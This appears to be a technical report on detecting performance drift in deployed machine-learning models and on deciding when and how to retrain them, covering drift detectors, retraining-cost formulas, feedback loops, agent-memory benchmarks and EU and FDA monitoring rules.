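The heart-disease results varied so much between runs that the dip at 20 cases may be due to chance. The researchers also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it on later ones. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the methods they compared it with.

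### When only the right answers change

All these detectors fail if the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, as might happen when a speed limit changes. The frozen model still gives the same estimates with the same confidence, so monitoring its outputs doesn't help.

Suppose the new limit cuts the share of estimates within five minutes of the actual time from 90% to 87%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still raises an alarm only 5% of the time, as it would if nothing had happened.

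*What Changed* (Oda, 2026) tested detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 cases. One detector, which trained a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones, found changes in the inputs after about 1,000 cases but missed every change that affected only the correct answers.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy before any right answers arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several, including importance weighting. This takes old cases with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the current inputs:

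estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

where cᵢ is 1 if the model got old case i right and 0 if it didn't, and w(x) is how much more common input x has become.

Suppose the delivery model gives good estimates for 95% of short trips and 75% of long ones. If three quarters of the old trips were short, its overall rate was 90%. If short trips now make up 60%, its estimated overall rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75%, or 87%. The company can calculate this as soon as it knows the new mix of trips.

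The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, meaning the model is still right on 95% of short trips and 75% of long ones. After the new speed limit, the mix of trips is the same as before, so the estimate stays at 90% even though the true rate is 87%. Importance weighting also needs old cases of every kind that now occurs, so it can't estimate accuracy on 20 km trips if the old data contain none.

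Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's average confidence. A model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time if its probabilities are accurate, but overgeneralisation tends to make those probabilities too high. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on a model's own outputs get worse under distribution shift. Its method compares the model's predictions with a reference that also draws on a second, more general model. The second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

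These methods may still miss small falls in accuracy. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most of the better method's estimates of the error rate were off by less than 0.1. They could still be off by several percentage points, which is too much to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%.

### Counting errors

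With labelled cases, the company can measure accuracy directly, but it may need many of them. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall (the test's power). The number of labelled cases it needs is approximately

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. The square roots are 0.300 and 0.336, so n is 0.603/0.0009, or about 670. At 100 labels a week, collecting them takes about seven weeks. The company should raise an alarm if the model is right on fewer than about 88.1% of those cases.

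Detecting a fall in accuracy to 84% would take about 180 labels, or two weeks, while detecting a smaller fall, to 89%, would take about 5,700 labels, or more than a year.

The calculation assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample, that the original accuracy is known exactly, and that the company tests only once, at the end. Repeating the same test every week would produce more false alarms. Late labels add further delay. For example, the veterans' model predicts events over the next 90 days, so its errors take three months to confirm.

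Error-rate detectors are designed for continuous checking. One of the oldest, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total S of unexpected errors. For a model that normally makes 10% errors, the rule might be

S ← max(0, S + e − 0.11)

where e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A wrong answer therefore adds 0.89, and a right one subtracts 0.11 unless the total is already near zero. At the normal error rate, S tends to drift down by 0.01 per case. If errors rise to 20%, it climbs by an average of 0.09 per case, and an alarm set at 10 goes off after about 110 cases. Lowering the alarm level would catch the change sooner, but chance runs of errors would trigger it more often.

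### Comparisons of error-rate detectors

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten error-rate detectors with default settings on 16 data streams. ADWIN, which compares errors from earlier and later periods, found the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but were slower. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse when the change was gradual.

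A detector's performance also depends on the model it monitors. In one stream, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one simple classifier and 1,408 with another. To limit this effect, Iovine and colleagues used the same simple type of classifier for their main comparison.

Oda's results for DDM look quite different, with false alarms in 80% of runs in which nothing changed. The two studies used different classifiers and measured false alarms differently. Oda counted runs with a false alarm, while Iovine and colleagues counted false alarms as a share of all alarms, leaving out repeats. A company therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and should test a detector on its own past data.

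Error-rate detectors can also raise alarms when the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. They did so on a stream Oda created in which only the inputs changed. Retraining after an alarm on this stream used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

Oda's own monitor distinguishes the two causes by training two classifiers to predict whether a case is old or recent. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the right answers. If including the answers improves the predictions, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. If old and recent inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that the cause can't be determined.

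| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Missed changes | Delay when detected (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one type of stream | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Inputs only | 0% | All changes in the answers alone | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The false-alarm figures combine several types of stream, which is why DDM's figure is below 80%. Oda's monitor was the most accurate but often slower than DDM or Page–Hinkley. Its perfect record covers only 40 runs on simple simulated data, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. It also needs labels to detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, the delay in detecting such a change rose from 1,300 cases to 2,300, though the monitor detected changes in the inputs as quickly as before.

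### Monitoring the ability to learn

None of these methods shows whether a model can still learn. A frozen model's ability to learn doesn't change, so engineers need to check it only if they keep training the same weights. They can adapt the test that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran with Vietnamese text:

1. Set aside a task that the main model will never train on, such as orders from one city. Fix the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps.
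2. Train a few fresh networks on this task as a baseline. Since the task stays the same, this is necessary only once.
3. Every few months, copy the current model, reset the copy's optimiser and train the copy on the task.
4. Record the copy's error on other orders from that city throughout the training, then discard the copy.
5. Compare this learning curve with earlier ones and with the baseline.

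The whole curve matters because the final error can hide a decline in the model's ability to learn. In the earlier delivery example, the lowest possible error was 4 minutes, and training cut the error from 10 minutes to 5.5, which was 75% of the removable error. Suppose a copy tested a year later starts at 7 minutes, because the main model has learned more from other cities, but again ends at 5.5. Training has then removed only 50% of the removable error. A single drop like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost plasticity, because the remaining error may be harder to remove.

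A learning curve is a more direct test than a count of dormant units because it measures learning itself. It can reveal a decline in learning caused by duplicated units, shrinking steps or something nobody has thought to measure. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' language models, the share of dormant units did not reliably track the decline. Counting them is still useful for finding a possible cause, which a learning curve can't identify.

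The main drawback is the extra computing time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens after every 40 billion tokens of main training, which added an eighth to the total. Testing after every fourth cycle would have added about 3%. The company also can't train its main model on the test data, and one fixed task may not represent everything the model will later have to learn.

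### Monitoring duties under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk AI systems but doesn't prescribe any of these tests. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under Article 72, providers must follow a documented plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

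In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new deadlines as December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for the remaining systems. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products.

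According to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a type of system already lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without additional obligations as long as its design remains unchanged. A frozen model can therefore remain exempt while its accuracy falls.

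## Comparisons of when and how to retrain

An outdated model needs retraining, but each retraining costs money because engineers have to collect and check new data, train the model, and test it before release. A company therefore has to weigh this cost against the losses from keeping the old model.

### The best interval when a model ages steadily

Suppose the delivery company's model loses accuracy at a constant rate. Its extra errors cost the company 2,000 dollars a month one month after a retrain, 4,000 dollars a month after two months, and so on. Each retrain costs 9,000 dollars and restores the model's original accuracy.

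Write c for the price of a retrain, a for the monthly growth in losses, and T for the number of months between retrains. Over one interval, the losses add up to aT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height aT. The average cost per month is then

c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/a) = √(2 × 9,000 / 2,000) = 3 months

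| Months between retrains | Retraining, per month | Losses from ageing, per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $4,500 | $2,000 | $6,500 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $2,250 | $4,000 | $6,250 |
| 6 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 |

Retraining a month earlier or later than the best interval adds less than 10% to the total cost, so the company needs only rough estimates of c and a. The best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a retrain, so a retrain that costs four times as much only doubles the interval.

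Real models seldom lose accuracy at a steady rate. Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, and Avast's old malware detectors regained some of their accuracy without retraining. Retraining at a fixed interval would therefore sometimes come too late and sometimes be unnecessary.

### Forecasting whether a retrain will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a decision that the company makes afresh in every period. The total cost of its decisions is proportional to

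C = αR + Σ eₜ

where R is the number of retrains and eₜ is the error rate, in period t, of whichever model is then in use. The ratio α is the price of one retrain divided by what the company would lose in a period if every prediction were wrong.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month and each wrong one costs $5. If retraining costs $9,000, α is 9,000/50,000, or 0.18. Retraining pays for itself only if the monthly reductions in error rate total more than 18 percentage points, such as 7 points a month for three months.

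Sometimes a company can rule out retraining from the start. Let L be the most that one extra period of training data could change the error rate on any later date. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule for T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With eight periods, an α of 0.5 and an L of 0.01, the limit is about 0.9, so the company should keep its model. L is hard to find, however, because general mathematical bounds on it are too loose to be useful.

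In other cases the company has to predict how well both its current model and a model that doesn't exist yet will perform. The researchers' method, UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster), does this as follows:

1. Test each past model on the data from every later period and record its error rate. A company typically has no more than 10 to 20 past models and datasets.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the date of the training data, the date of the test data, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted.
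3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution over error rates, because a forecast from so few examples is uncertain.
4. Use these distributions to estimate the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including the later decisions that would follow from each choice.
5. For each choice, find the cost that it has a 95% chance of staying below. Retrain if this figure is lower for retraining.
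6. Add the new results in the next period and repeat.

Step 5 makes the method cautious. Suppose keeping the model has a typical cost of 2.5 but could plausibly reach 3.4, while retraining has a typical cost of 2.6 and could reach 3.0. UPF would retrain because the highest plausible cost is lower, even though keeping the model has a slightly lower typical cost. This rule worked better than a version that ignored the uncertainty.

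Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real datasets: electricity prices in New South Wales, flight delays, Yelp reviews that might be fake, video game reviews and wildlife photographs. They also generated two artificial datasets, one with changed inputs and one with concept drift. They compared UPF with three drift detectors, which triggered a retrain at every alarm, and with three versions of CARA. CARA is an earlier method that weighs the cost of retraining against an estimate of how badly the old model will do on new data. One version uses this estimate to choose a fixed interval between retrains.

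Over a range of values of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, while CARA's was slightly lower on flight delays. On the animal photographs, UPF closed 55% of the gap between the best rival and a perfect schedule worked out in hindsight. The figure was 47% on electricity prices and close to zero on the Yelp reviews. All the models were classifiers, most of them collections of decision trees, so the trials don't show how well the method would forecast the performance of a language model.

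### Schedules and alarms

The results for electricity prices show how each method responds as the retraining cost, C, increases. Accuracy is averaged over all periods.

| Method | Cheap retraining (α = 0.1) | Expensive retraining (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the ADWIN detector | 1.0 retrains, 70% accuracy, cost 2.47 | 1.0 retrains, 70% accuracy, cost 3.27 |
| Fixed interval chosen by CARA | 1.0 retrains, 69% accuracy, cost 2.54 | 1.0 retrains, 69% accuracy, cost 3.34 |
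| CARA's performance threshold | 0.3 retrains, 66% accuracy, cost 2.73 | No retrains, 65% accuracy, cost 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 retrains, 75% accuracy, cost 2.24 | 0.1 retrains, 68% accuracy, cost 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 retrains, 83% accuracy, cost 1.93 | No retrains, 66% accuracy, cost 2.68 |

ADWIN's alarms don't depend on α, the penalty for each retrain, so it triggered the same retrains at both values of α. UPF retrained far more often when the penalty was lower, though still less than half as often as the best schedule.

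Whether retraining on alarms beat retraining at a fixed interval depended on the detector. The fixed interval cost less than FHDDM, which monitors the model's error rate, on all five real datasets, but more on the two artificial ones. ADWIN, which in these trials monitored how common each label was, beat the fixed interval on six of the seven datasets.

An error alarm shows that the old model has got worse, but not that a new one would do better, and better detection can't change that. If a storm makes delivery times erratic, for example, a retrained model may fail just as badly. An alarm can also come before there is enough new data to learn from. Retraining on a schedule avoids neither problem, but it catches declines too slow to set off an alarm, and engineers can plan around it. A company can combine the two by keeping a schedule but training a trial model early when an alarm goes off,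 and releasing that model only if it clearly beats the old one on recent cases.

### Recalibrating instead of retraining

Correcting a model's probabilities takes less work than retraining it. If loans with a predicted default risk of 10% defaulted 14% of the time last year, a lender can treat this year's 10% predictions as 14%. Such a correction can't improve how the model ranks borrowers, because it keeps them in the same order.

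Rahman and Tabassum compared the options in their replay of nine years of loans. They recalibrated with isotonic regression, which corrects the probabilities without reversing the order of any two borrowers. They also tested a policy that acted only when the data had shifted. It retrained the model after a severe shift, and recalibrated it after a moderate shift if the probabilities had become inaccurate. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across groups of loans with similar predictions. The costs are in units that the researchers assigned, 5 for a retrain and 1 for a recalibration.

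| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Act only after a shift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration improved calibration almost as much as yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the cost, but it did not improve ranking. It also made the model's performance vary more from year to year, perhaps because each correction relied on a single year of loans.

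The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement in AUC with only one retrain and two recalibrations, but Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored it, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. Its cost is also unclear. By the paper's own figures, one retrain and two recalibrations cost 7, so the reported 12 may include the initial training.

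The study does not include the cost of a bad loan, so it can't show which policy is cheapest overall. A lender would first have to convert the difference in AUC into money. For a large lender, even a small improvement in ranking could be worth more than the cost of nine retrains.

### Which data to train on

After a change, old data are plentiful but partly wrong, and new data are right but scarce. A small calculation shows how to balance them. Suppose a new speed limit makes the average delivery 2 minutes longer, and single deliveries vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The company has 900 orders from before the change and n from after it. If it estimates the new average by giving the old orders a total weight of w, the expected squared error is

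(2w)² + w² × 100/900 + (1 − w)² × 100/n

The first part comes from using outdated orders, and the other two come from chance variation in the old and new orders.

| Orders used | Error with 10 new orders | Error with 100 new orders |
|---|---|---|
| All, each counted equally | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| New only | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Best mixture | 2.9 (71% weight on old orders) | 0.8 (20% weight on old orders) |

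The company does better to keep the old orders when it has only ten new ones, even though the old ones are off by two minutes, and to drop them when it has 100. A mixture is best in both cases. The right mixture depends on the size of the change, which the company doesn't know in advance, but it can test several mixtures on recent orders kept out of training.

A neural network learns many relations at once, and a new speed limit changes only some of them. The old data are still useful for learning the others, such as how long a particular restaurant takes to cook. Old data also help to prevent forgetting, and mixing in earlier years' data worked best in the *CoPeP* trial. Recent data alone may also lack conditions that occur once a year.

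### Old weights or new ones

Retraining from the old weights, called a warm start, usually costs less than training from scratch, but the resulting network can be less accurate. Suppose a warm start cuts the price of a retrain from 9,000 to 4,000 dollars. Under the cost formula, the best interval between retrains falls from three months to two, and the average cost falls from 6,000 to 4,000 dollars a month. The warm start is then worthwhile unless its lower accuracy costs the company more than 2,000 dollars a month.

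That comparison may not hold for ever, because a network that loses plasticity recovers less accuracy with each warm start. If occasional tests against a fresh network show this loss, the company could switch to the fresh network or partly reset the old one.

### When a model has changed its own training data

Retraining can do harm if people have acted on the model's predictions. In the earlier example, 40% of the flagged patients would fall ill without treatment, but only 10% do because doctors respond to the warnings. A model retrained on these records would put the group's risk at 10%. If it flags only patients with a risk above 20%, it would stop flagging this group. Doctors would then stop giving the extra treatment, and 40% of the group would fall ill.

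Mixing old and new records only delays the failure. If half the records date from before the hospital started using the model, the retrained model estimates the risk at 25% and keeps flagging the group. Once more than two thirds of the records date from after the hospital started using it, the estimate drops below 20%.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback with clinical models and found that retraining could make them less accurate. The size of the effect in a real hospital depends on how often staff act on the alerts and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to use assumed values for both.

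Lending has a related problem. Rahman and Tabassum's data cover only granted loans, so they contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. If a model wrongly rejects a certain kind of borrower, retraining on granted loans gives it little or no evidence of the mistake.

More data of the same kind won't correct either error. The hospital could record which patients received treatment because of an alert and include that in the training data. But if doctors treat every flagged patient, the records still won't show what would have happened without treatment. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would provide the clearest evidence, but this may be unethical once doctors know the alerts help. A lender can more easily approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject, and accept some losses in return for the information.

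### Adapting without new weights

A language model can use new information from its prompt without retraining. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can keep its whole history in the prompt, write notes for later use, or search a store of past experience.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents learn from experience. It has six series of tasks, including repairing software, forecasting outbreaks and playing poker, each with a hidden pattern that an agent could discover. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores more for using fewer searches. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

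A capable model might do well on such tasks without learning anything along the way. To separate learning from prior ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each agent both with its history and without it, and calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The table shows selected results, averaged over the six series, with 95% confidence intervals.

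| What the agent kept | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Its whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Memories that the Mem0 system extracts and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| A playbook that the ACE system updates after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |

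The best agent captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notes and playbooks, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as keeping the whole history. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may learn more from the same experience. Each series had only tens of tasks, and a history of years of work would not fit in a prompt.

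Overgeneralisation can affect stored experience as well as weights. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory systems also added false generalisations and kept outdated facts.

Experience from one kind of task can interfere with performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code over 12 rounds and store useful instructions as they went. When each agent retrieved only instructions from the same family of tasks, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons with tasks in random order, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than a memory that never changed, so sharing a memory was slightly worse than not updating it.

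Interference of this kind is easy to miss if a benchmark orders its tasks arbitrarily. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tests for paying too little attention to how tasks relate to one another. Its benchmark uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine what they learned in different tasks, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). *ContinualSkillBench* links 100 subtasks in each of five fields and reports that working through them in order usually helps, though the benefit varies widely by model and field.

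Despite these weaknesses, prompts suit some changes better than retraining. The delivery company could add a note about a new speed limit to a customer-service assistant's prompt within minutes, and delete it if the law changed back. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a model could use facts in its prompt more flexibly than facts from fine-tuning. But a note helps only if someone knows what has changed and can describe it, which would be hard if cooking times had shifted at thousands of restaurants.

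### Which remedy fits which failure

New data can fix a stale model, because the model can still learn, but may not fix overgeneralisation. For example, another year of orders from the courier agent's training cities would only teach it again to choose the nearest courier. The agent needs enough orders in which the nearest courier is on the wrong side of a river. The number needed varies by task, as the CoinRun and maze experiments showed.

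Fresher or more varied data doesn't restore lost plasticity, because the problem is in the model's weights. The company has to replace or partly reset those weights before training on the new data. Stored notes don't restore plasticity either, but they may let the company delay the next round of training.

Training a new network on recent and varied data avoids all three problems, but it requires a full training run and discards anything the old weights had learned from data the company no longer holds. It is therefore worth finding out which problem a model has before training a replacement from scratch.

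### Approving changes in advance

Regulation can add to the work of retraining AI in medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to apply again.

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for future changes when it first applies. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain:

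- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, testing and release, and sets the standards that each new version must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, with measures to reduce the risks.

The maker of a sepsis alarm, for instance, might plan to retrain its model every year on new hospital records and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as before without more false alarms. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release each version that meets these standards without a new application. This lowers c in the cost formula and shortens the best interval between retrainings.

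The manufacturer has to follow the plan closely. If a retrained model misses its targets, releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan, and the FDA could seize the product or go to court to stop its sale. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. A plan therefore helps more with changes the manufacturer can foresee, such as a gradual shift in its patients, than with unexpected ones. It permits retraining but doesn't require it, so a stale model can stay in use.

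The guidance is not legally binding. FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a final document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which could help other countries adopt such plans.

Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not use these plans between 2023 and 2025, according to research described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The rules for devices built on generative AI, such as language models, are less settled. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October on how to assess these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. The discussion paper does not set new policy, according to MedTech Dive.
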